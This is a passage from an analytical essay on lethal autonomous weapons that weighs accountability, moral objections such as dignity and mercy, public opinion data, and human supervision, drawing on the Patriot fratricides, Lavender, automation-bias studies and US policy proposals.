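Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the draft rules for governments to consider in November 2026 assigned no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. Makers often know a weapon's weaknesses best, so liability could encourage them to test it properly and warn buyers. But it would be unfair to blame them for every misuse, such as when an army sends a weapon into a town against its maker's warning.

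### No culprit, or no evidence?

Investigators may learn exactly what happened and find that it was an honest mistake and nobody was at fault. Better records wouldn't make anyone criminally liable for it. In other cases, investigators may suspect that somebody was reckless but have no way to prove it. Extending the law to recklessness wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, the requirement that a person answer for the result. Machines could be more traceable than people. A frightened soldier may not remember why he fired, but a computer can store what its sensors detected and which options it rejected.

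For that to help an inquiry, the army would need to keep at least these records:

| When | What to record | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Who authorised the mission, its area and time limit, the target profile, the confidence threshold, a copy of the software, and the test results and intelligence the commander saw | Whether the commander took an unjustified risk |
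| During flight | Position, camera images, labels and scores for possible targets, loss of the radio link, and any attempt to stop the attack | What the software mistook for a target, and whether anyone could have intervened |
| After the strike | Images of the damage and reports of casualties | Who died, and whether the same fault might happen again |

With the software and the images, investigators could rerun the decision. They could also change part of an image, such as a tool in someone's hand, to find out what caused the mistake. Nobody can do that with a soldier's memory. Software that learns during the flight would be harder to examine, because investigators would need a copy from the moment of the strike.

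A drone without a radio link usually destroys its flight records when it explodes. Its memory card could hold video of the whole flight, but the card would be close to the warhead. An armoured recorder might survive but would add weight. A second drone could film the strike if it could get its video back to base.

But jamming and the explosion don't affect records made before launch, which matter most for judging a commander. An army has no technical excuse for being unable to say who sent a drone, where, and with what settings. Filler recommends tamper-resistant logs that let investigators trace every lethal outcome to a human authorisation.

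Ukrainian investigators could read the code from the Zaporizhzhia drone because it was unencrypted, but the next drone's code may be encrypted, or the drone may be completely destroyed. The code also didn't show what the operators believed about the petrol station or what their superiors had approved. Any records of that would be in Russia. An army that investigates itself has a motive to suppress evidence, so good records help victims only if someone outside the army can read them.

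### Feeling less responsible

People who are responsible for a killing may not feel responsible for it. Filler (2026) argues that the gravest danger of military AI is that leaders will use its outputs as "moral insulation". Software divides a killing into steps such as classifying data, scoring confidence and checking for collateral damage. Each person can then feel like a technician, and the leader can feel that the system authorised the strike. Leaders may also claim that they didn't know enough to be responsible, which shifts blame to operators who had little power to intervene.

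*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a similar "moral buffer". Asaro likewise expects commanders to feel less responsible as systems become more sophisticated and less predictable.

These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements of how commanders behave. One piece of evidence is the strike on the school in Minab, where some staff had relied on the Maven software to catch outdated intelligence, although its maker accepted no responsibility for that. But Minab involved decision-support software. With an autonomous weapon, the effect could be weaker because the commander can't blame a recommendation on the screen, or stronger because the commander never sees the person about to be killed.

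Filler's remedy is to require commanders to understand the weapon well enough to explain when and why it is reliable before they can delegate killing to it. Filler also warns against refusing to use a more precise weapon just to feel innocent, because the civilians it would have saved will die. Both points support Robillard's worry about the responsibility gap, which is that some commanders will gladly agree if philosophers tell them nobody is responsible for what the weapon does.

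### How often does anyone get punished now?

No army punishes every wrongful killing, so it would be unfair to compare autonomous weapons with an army that does. The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner, and the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his service in command. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the American military disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. Its investigators concluded the attack wasn't a war crime because the crew hadn't known they were hitting a hospital. The military punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians.

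No reliable figure seems to exist for how often armies worldwide punish such errors. The best large sample comes from The New York Times, where Azmat Khan reported in 2021 on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian casualties from airstrikes, mainly in Iraq and Syria. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The sample covers only one country's air war, and because the Pentagon was assessing its own conduct, some of those strikes may have deserved punishment.

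Courts do punish deliberate killings. An American military court sentenced Robert Bales, a soldier, to life in prison for murdering 16 Afghan villagers in 2012. Sparrow's example of an aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers is closer to that crime than to Kunduz or Kabul. If a future weapon could do such a thing for its own reasons, courts could no longer punish such killings as they do now. Today's drones are more likely to make mistakes, for which courts rarely punish anyone.

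Autonomous weapons might therefore prevent few convictions, but they could make wrongful deaths harder to explain. After the Kunduz strike, investigators could question the crew and publish an account of why it had fired. If the strike had come from a drone with no communications link and no surviving recorder, they could have questioned only the people who launched it, who might not have known what it had attacked.

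## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it errs less?

Suppose an army had a hunting drone that killed fewer innocent people than any soldier would. It recognised people who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and its makers and the state that used it accepted full liability for its actions. Nobody has built such a machine, but philosophers imagine one to set aside objections about errors and blame. Any objection that remains must be to letting a machine decide to kill. The ICRC also separates objections to the technology's limits from those that would apply however capable it became, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

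Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, called for a pause in developing these weapons when he was the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he proposes a blind test in which experts look at the results of strikes and try to tell which ones a machine chose. If the machine consistently matched or beat humans, he would consider its targeting good enough. He doesn't demand perfection, because people break the law of war so often. He still concludes that states should not let fully autonomous weapons kill people, even if they could save many lives.

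Making few errors wouldn't be enough to make the machine perfect, because it also matters who suffers from them. French, in *War and Technology*, gives the example of medical software that makes fewer mistakes than army medics but consistently underestimates the survival chances of patients of one race or gender. Targeting software could have the same fault. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten people a year, one of them from a minority, and the machine wrongly kills five, four of them from that minority. The machine would halve the total number of wrongful deaths but quadruple the number among the minority. Better engineering could correct this, so the perfect machine must also spread its errors fairly.

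### Dignity

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that nobody can legitimately hand an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. He bases this on the human rights to life and due process. A court may not condemn a defendant without a hearing, however accurate its guess. He thinks soldiers and states have a comparable duty in war to ensure that a human makes a considered and informed decision before taking a life, "in each and every case". Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism" and sees much in its favour, but takes a different approach.

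Symons's *Banning killer robots* reports a related argument from Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch. She says a machine can't understand the significance of losing a life. Its algorithms turn lives into numbers, so it treats the people it kills, civilians or soldiers, as objects. Partly for this reason, Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

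But an artillery shell doesn't understand human life either. The gunners who fire it do, but so does the commander who launches an autonomous drone. Human planners also turn lives into numbers when they estimate how many civilians a strike will kill. So a weapon's inability to understand what a life is can't be enough to make using it wrong.

Defenders of the dignity argument must hold that launching a hunting drone leaves the commander's judgement too far removed from the killing. Asaro's phrase "in each and every case" suggests this, but it is unclear what counts as a case. If each person killed is a case, the duty to apply human judgement rules out most artillery fire, because gunners seldom know who is in the trench. If each attack is a case, a commander who has studied an area carefully before sending in a drone may have done enough. The comparison with courts is also weak, because soldiers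 are allowed to kill enemy soldiers who have committed no crime, without any hearing.

Some critics think words like "dignity" and "humanity" are too vague to be useful here. Chengeta responds in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* that the idea of humanity, which he compares with the African notion of *ubuntu*, has already shaped human rights law and the law of war. A vague idea can have clear applications, such as the ban on torture, but it is unclear whether dignity or humanity rules out an autonomous weapon that kills only lawful targets.

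The people in danger might also prefer the machine. A villager who is half as likely to die if the army sends drones instead of soldiers could reasonably feel that staying alive does more for her dignity than having a human decide to kill her. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's similar claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow calls this preference a red herring because the civilians did nothing to cause the conflict and must choose between two threats to their lives, so their consent is in effect coerced.

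Sparrow is right that such a preference can't justify the attack, but it still matters if the attack will happen anyway. A hostage who asks for water hasn't consented to being a hostage, yet a captor who refuses the water makes the wrong worse. Similarly, the villager's preference is a good reason to use the safer weapon in a war already being fought. It has no bearing on the enemy soldier the drone is meant to kill, who may well prefer a less accurate opponent.

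### Respect between enemies

Sparrow bases his own objection on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". Killing can meet this condition, as when a soldier shoots an enemy soldier in response to the threat that person poses. A soldier who shoots a child to demoralise the enemy does not meet it, because he merely uses the child.

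Sparrow thinks it is too quick to conclude that this relationship is missing with an autonomous weapon because nobody decides whether a particular person should live or die. A robot that isn't a moral agent is a tool, so the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. When a soldier lays a landmine, the victim hasn't even been determined yet. If using missiles and mines is compatible with respect, then not knowing the victim can't be what makes using an autonomous weapon disrespectful. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about mines.

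Sparrow's final argument relies on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as mutilation can change, but the duty to respect the dead is much more stable. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt, because most people already understand it that way. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty against autonomous weapons, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. He can also answer people who want to see how the weapons perform before banning them, because he objects to their use whatever the effects.

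This argument avoids the problem of the artillery shell, because few people see shelling enemy soldiers as an insult to their humanity. But conventions about weapons can change. Sparrow gives the example of chemical weapons, which governments prohibited after long argument. Conversely, some British admirals once thought submarines underhand, and navies now treat them as ordinary. On Sparrow's account, killer robots would no longer express disrespect if an army used them until nobody found them shocking. Anyone who thinks the robots wronged their first victims will find it odd that they don't wrong later victims in the same way.

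### The right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to letting machines decide to kill. The first is that machines will make moral mistakes, because moral judgement can't be reduced to rules for a computer to follow. This objection doesn't apply to a machine that is assumed to make no mistakes. The second is that even a machine that always picked the right target would not pick it for the right reasons, because it can't treat anything as a reason.

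Purves and colleagues support this with the example of a racist who longs to kill members of an ethnic group and enlists when his country fights a just war against them. He obeys the law and shoots only lawful targets, but most people would still be disturbed to see an army send him. Most would also be disturbed to see it send a sociopath who feels nothing about killing, and Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

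The example of the racist soldier supports their argument less than it first seems to. If the soldier next to him could permissibly have shot the same enemy, it is hard to see why the racist's shot wronged the victim. His hatred makes him a bad man and gives us good reason to fear what he will do when nobody is watching, but the perfect machine poses no such danger. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that a machine can't act for the wrong reasons, while real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right ones. An army that preferred soldiers because they act for the right reasons would be comparing the machine with ideal soldiers it doesn't have.

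Landmines pose a further problem for the objection about reasons. The objection doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because the mine doesn't choose whom to kill. If engineers add software that lets the mine spare children, it starts to choose, without having any reasons of its own. The objection then applies to the mine that spares children but not to the one that kills them. Purves and colleagues accept this but reply that sparing children could outweigh the objection.

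Purves and colleagues argue that there is a strong reason not to use autonomous weapons, but that other considerations can outweigh it. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, which rejects their argument, wrongly describes it as showing that using such weapons is impermissible. Because the reason can be outweighed, Purves and colleagues need to say how strong it is. If soldiers wrongly killed ten people in 1,000 strikes and the machine killed five, an army that still sent soldiers would be accepting five more innocent deaths so that the choices were made by humans, who can act for the right reasons. The reason would have to be very strong to justify that.

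### Public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens clause, from the 1899 Hague peace conference. Governments there couldn't agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, and the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed wording to cover whatever the treaty left out. Additional Protocol I contains a modern version, which keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies.

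Lawyers disagree about how far the Martens Clause restricts weapons. On a modest reading, it means only that a weapon isn't lawful just because no treaty bans it, since customary law still applies. On an ambitious reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful even if it breaks no other rule. In 1996 the International Court of Justice praised the clause as an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology, but it didn't conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. It would be surprising if the clause alone outlawed a drone that spared civilians.

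The ambitious reading also requires someone to find out what the public conscience is. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three uses were lethal and three were not, and each group covered three levels of automation. The table gives the average of the nine national results.

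| | Least automated | Middle | Most automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | 5.27 (finding supply routes in satellite images) | 5.15 (recommending evacuation routes) | 5.10 (controlling drones that disrupt communications) |
| Lethal | 5.05 (identifying targets for air strikes) | 4.92 (suggesting attacks during combat) | 4.51 (destroying enemy units without human intervention) |

Support fell with both lethality and automation, and most sharply where the two were combined. Moving from the middle level to full automation made almost no difference for non-lethal uses but lowered support for lethal ones by about 0.4 points. The autonomous lethal system had the lowest rating in every country, but that rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). In Taiwan it was 5.06.

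Respondents to the same survey strongly agreed, averaging 6.0 out of 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. They also tended to agree, at 5.4, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The wording may partly explain this apparent contradiction. The question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", so some people may have imagined a gun shooting down drones. The ratings also leave out people who felt unable to judge, including the 28.5 per cent of the French sample who couldn't assess any of the six uses. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no ratings, so the averages probably overstate support a little.

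These results weaken Sparrow's argument from convention. Revulsion at mutilating corpses is widespread and fairly stable, but the public seems to condemn autonomous weapons in general while half-accepting a particular one. The survey also left out people in Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose views of these weapons may be very different.

Clearer results wouldn't settle the moral question either. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and they were wrong. People's opinions can also depend on morally irrelevant beliefs. Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support for the autonomous lethal system was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy grow. This belief predicted support about four times as strongly as principled opposition to lethal autonomy predicted the reverse. Whether AI helps the economy grow has no bearing on whether being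 killed by a machine wrongs a soldier. The survey questions also didn't mention error rates, so the results can't show what people would think of a machine that killed fewer innocents than soldiers do.

### Mercy, and tanks with people inside

A narrower objection holds up better against these counterexamples. When a machine selects an enemy soldier to kill, he loses the chance that someone will look at him and decide not to shoot. The law of war limits whom soldiers may kill, but it doesn't require them to kill everyone they lawfully can. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers, because he saw him as a fellow human being. The man was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could have shot him.

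French tells a similar story from Somalia, where an American colonel refused to fire on three tanks as they turned their guns towards his unit. Children then climbed out of the tanks. The colonel avoided a terrible mistake by holding fire, but the perfect machine would have avoided it too. Orwell's case is better evidence of what would be lost, because shooting would have been lawful.

Engineers could program some mercy into a machine, such as a rule against shooting people who are half-dressed, but they would have to think of each case in advance. Distance doesn't necessarily prevent mercy. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that a soldier's virtues still matter. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and make killing more routine. Researchers could test this claim. If it is true, an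 army that delegates killing to machines may also become less merciful when it uses other weapons.

The objection, then, is that a human should decide whether to kill a particular person whenever one reasonably can. This allows most artillery fire, because gunners usually can't see the individuals they fire at. It counts against anti-personnel mines, but many states already ban those. A hateful soldier who obeys the law can at least change his mind. The villager who prefers the safer machine shows the objection's limits, since a chance of mercy for enemy soldiers can't justify many more civilian deaths.

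An army that accepted this objection could not send autonomous drones to hunt people if having pilots choose the targets would lead to few extra deaths. That may have been true of the attack near Bakhmut, since piloted drones inspected the same area afterwards. But the army could still send an autonomous drone if jamming prevented it from using piloted ones and the alternative was shelling that would kill more civilians.

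The objection doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, or to an attack on an empty fuel depot. Heyns limits his argument to force against people, and Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on systems designed or used to target people. But tanks and trucks usually have crews. Software may identify a tank more reliably than it identifies a fighter in a village, which partly answers the objection about errors, but the people inside the tank still die because a machine chose it as a target. If a human should decide whether to kill vehicle crews too, the restriction has to cover crewed vehicles, including many of the targets that armies most want autonomous weapons to destroy.

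## Does human supervision meet the objections?

Most proposals for governing these weapons keep a person in charge. In principle this meets all three objections, since a supervisor can catch the machine's errors, answer for those that get through, and ensure that a human makes the decision to kill. Supervision works only if the supervisor can overrule the machine and sometimes does.

### Two conditions for control

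Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Diplomats have used it ever since, partly because it doesn't specify how much control is meaningful.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the best-known attempt to define such control. It sets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if a commander would spare a truck because it had children in it, the weapon must behave differently when children are there. The "tracing" condition requires that the weapon's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible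 for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each target, which is sensible. A drone that reliably spared everyone its commander would have spared could meet both conditions if the commander understood it well. Having an officer approve every proposal unread would not satisfy either one. But the tracking condition is very demanding. Shaya's radar networks recognised vehicles partly by the ground underneath them. The ground is not a reason to kill anyone, so a weapon that relied on it in this way would fail the condition even when it hit the right target.

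A weapon that met both conditions would answer the objections about errors and blame. It wouldn't satisfy Asaro, who wants a person to consider each killing, because the software would still choose who died.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets a looser standard. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2018 the American government told other states that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who studied an area carefully and then launched a hunting drone could meet that standard.

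Even officials misdescribe the directive, which sets requirements for autonomous weapons but doesn't ban them. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". An army colonel made much the same claim in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called it "simply wrong".

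The main safeguard in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is a review by senior officials before development and again before use. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is or whether it has ever blocked a weapon.

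The 2023 text apparently still applies, although the White House's deadline for an update passed in early September. The June 2026 memorandum that set the deadline also ordered yearly reviews afterwards, as CSIS notes. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn against a hasty rewrite. He feared that weaker testing would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might provoke such incidents to get allies to restrict or revoke American access to bases.

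Congress may turn the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft, approved in committee in June, that would make the human-judgement standard and the existing reviews legal requirements. The draft would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selects targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. The negotiated text of the whole defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, may have changed or removed these provisions.

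The draft shows how hard the standard is to apply to a jammed drone. The draft would require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, which a drone can't do without a radio link. Read strictly, the rule would ban the kind of weapon that jamming makes most attractive, but a looser reading would require only that controllers could supervise the drone when its radio worked.

### How people behave as supervisors

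In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how readily people defer to a machine when deciding whether to kill. They ran two experiments with more than 500 people. Each participant played a drone operator and saw eight photographs in quick succession, with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change the decision.

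The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. They were right about 70 per cent of the time before hearing from the robot and not much better than chance afterwards. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. The task was designed to leave participants unsure, but they had no evidence that the robot's memory was good enough to make its advice worth taking.

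For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger and more varied sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors.

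Neither study tested professionals at their own job, and professionals may resist bad advice better. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The 7 per cent isn't directly comparable with Holbrook's figures, which count only the cases in which the robot disagreed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, however, found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

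One possible remedy is to make supervisors judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), by Agudo and colleagues, found that wrong advice about defendants' guilt harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before making their own than when they saw it afterwards. An army could similarly hide the software's label until an officer had studied the image. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still deferred to the machine.

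A good supervisor can raise the share of targets that are lawful. In the imaginary town with 20 fighters, the detector flagged 19 fighters and 20 civilians. Suppose an officer rejects 80 per cent of the flagged civilians and mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the flagged fighters. The army then strikes about 17 fighters and 4 civilians, so 81 per cent of its targets are lawful. If the officer instead approves 90 per cent of both groups, the share is 49 per cent, the same as with no officer.

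### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has trained crews and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system's software misclassified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

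Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, takes its account of both cases from John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army. The operator who fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to act. The Army responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a missile couldn't fire unless somebody took a deliberate step. On 2 April a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the system was set up to engage automatically on that order.

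The Army had put a human step into the process, and someone took that step without meaning to fire. Any supervisor who doesn't understand exactly what the machine will do next can make the same mistake.

The Patriot crews also saw only friendly aircraft, because Iraq's air force didn't fly. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights within reach of some 60 Patriot units. With so many flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody eventually. The board found that the crews had learned to trust the software, under procedures meant for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

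Organisations can encourage their crews to trust the machine or to rely on their own judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, contrasts the Army's inclination to trust the Patriot with the Navy's preference for human judgement on its Aegis ships. But the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an airliner after misreading a correct display. More human control would probably have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

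### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on software called Lavender. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 10 per cent were wrong, and approved the list for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

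The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the army's records of who checked what.

If the officers' account is right, the check was almost useless against the errors that mattered, because a man whom the software had mistaken for a militant would pass it. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, although the army didn't strike everyone on the list.

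The machine's speed doesn't explain the 20 seconds. The table shows how much work it would take officers, each working 160 hours a month, to check the entire list.

| Time spent on each name | Total hours | Officers needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 116 |

A large army at war could find 116 officers. Half an hour might still be too little to establish who somebody is, and information about where a target is sleeping goes out of date. But striking a suspected militant at home is less urgent than stopping an incoming missile, so an army that spends only 20 seconds on the decision is mostly doing so by choice.

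### What inquiries have found about Iran

Inquiries have established little about AI-assisted targeting in the American war against Iran in 2026. The clearest finding is that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. No inquiry seems to have published how many targets software proposed, how long officers spent on each, or how often the software was wrong.

At Minab, staff apparently skipped a check because they assumed the Maven software was doing it. Holbrook's experiment doesn't measure this form of automation bias, in which nobody gives in to bad advice from a machine. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warned of a related danger before the war, in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They argue that users will stretch a decision-support system to untested jobs unless its tasks are clearly defined. They worry most about systems built on language models, because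 an operator who can chat with the software about anything may come to treat it as a colleague. A supervisor therefore has to know what the software doesn't do, which is harder to see on a screen than what it does.

### Supervision costs speed and needs a link

Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was on the way to "crowding out human decision-making". Geiss linked this to the pace of operations, since AI lets armed forces strike an unprecedented number of targets each day (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

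Suppose 50 drones each find a possible target within the same five minutes. One supervisor would have six seconds to judge each target, while ten supervisors dividing the work would have a minute for each, which may be enough for a tank in an open field. So an army can often allow more time for each decision by adding supervisors, provided the targets stay put. Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem on a ship under missile attack, which may sink if someone takes a minute to decide.

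A broken radio link is a harder problem, because adding supervisors doesn't help if none of them can reach the drone. The jamming that makes autonomy useful also prevents anyone from calling the weapon back, so the arguments for and against autonomy are, in ARI's words, "built from the same set of facts".

A weapon can sometimes keep partial contact with its operators. ARI quotes Paul Scharre's point that people need only approve the target, not steer the weapon, to stay in charge of it. A compressed photograph takes much less data than live video, so a drone might get one out through a gap in the jamming and wait for a yes or no. It could hold fire if no answer came. An army that accepted this rule would lose some strikes to jamming, and its enemy would have one more reason to jam. Ukraine and Russia could measure how many strikes such an army would lose, but neither seems to have published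 a figure.

### Five seconds by law

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission needed it, as long as they notified Congress. Urgent defensive systems, such as missile-defence guns, would be exempt.

ARI concludes from research on attention, including a laboratory study of drivers, that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they gain little more after about seven. Seven seconds may be enough to take in a road, but it isn't enough to find out whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or is guarding his goats, which may take ten minutes of watching or a telephone call.

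The five-second figure is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own account of the Patriot, in which the difference between manual and automatic modes became meaningless at ten seconds or less. By that reasoning, five seconds is too short. The check that Lavender's users reportedly made would pass the test, since it lasted four times as long. The proposal also doesn't specify whether a weapon may fire if the person does nothing for five seconds. If it may, the person has only a veto, and the software still makes the lethal decision.

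ARI concedes that time alone does not guarantee effective supervision, and says that supervisors also need training, a display that shows why the machine chose the target, and superiors who want them to question its choice. The more useful part of the proposal is its default, which would require an army to justify each decision to remove the human and let Congress find out how often this happened. But a drone that loses its link would need a waiver every time, so waivers will become routine if jamming is common.

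ARI also wants each system to have a certificate before the Pentagon awards a contract. The certificate would list the system's training data, its known failures and the uses it is unsuited to. Unlike a five-second pause, it would help a commander whose drone is about to fly out of contact.

### Judgement before launch

If nobody can supervise the drone in flight, a person can still decide beforehand what it may do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could not speak for themselves. The commander would work out with experts, without time pressure, what the weapon may do while out of contact, and would take responsibility for the result.

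Before authorising the system, commanders would have to rehearse with it in simulation, not just sign a form. The simulation would run slower than real time if the system acts too fast to follow, and faster if it spends weeks doing almost nothing. Commanders would also need to understand the system's logic, its stopping conditions and the probabilities involved. A commander given only part of the relevant information couldn't properly authorise the system, just as a misled patient can't properly consent to treatment.

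Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody foresaw when the patient signed. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that the machine's commitments won't change after the agreement.

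That reliability is also a weakness. A doctor can see that a directive doesn't fit the case and ask the family. If the tanks in Tan's example scatter while the swarm is on its way, the drones can only follow their instructions. A patient who signs a directive also bears its consequences. Devitt notes that commanders still risk moral injury and legal responsibility, but the people who could be killed, such as a farmer in the search area, have never heard of the directive.

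An advance directive is most effective against the objection about blame, because it leaves a signed record of what the commander knew and authorised. It reduces errors only if the commander rules out, during planning, missions in which the weapon is likely to make them.

### Limits on place, time and target

The simplest way to rule out such missions is to restrict where the weapon may search, for how long and for what. Suppose civilian vehicles cross an area at random times, about one every two hours. The chance that at least one will appear is 4 per cent during a five-minute search and 95 per cent during a six-hour search. Shortening the search therefore removes most of the opportunities for the software to mistake a civilian's car for a target, without changing the software. It also means that the commander's information is minutes old when the drone strikes.

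Limits on target type help for a different reason. A drone that attacks only working air-defence radars doesn't have to judge anyone's behaviour, and these radars are military by nature. The commander can therefore know before launch that almost anything the drone selects will be a lawful target, although people may still be standing beside it.

These limits work without a radio link and reduce speed only slightly. But the army can't send such a drone to search a city for six hours for men with rifles, which is the mission where errors are most likely. An army under pressure will be tempted to widen the area or lengthen the search. Both limits are only settings, so somebody outside the unit needs to check the mission records.

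If the weapon is tightly limited, a commander can make most of the judgements at launch that a supervisor would have made later. This is true when the target is a radar, and perhaps when it is a column of tanks that scouts saw five minutes ago. It isn't true when the targets are people in a town, because the commander can't know at launch who will walk into view. A commander who decides in advance also can't see an enemy soldier and choose to spare him, as Orwell did in Spain.

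## Could a refusal to build such systems work?

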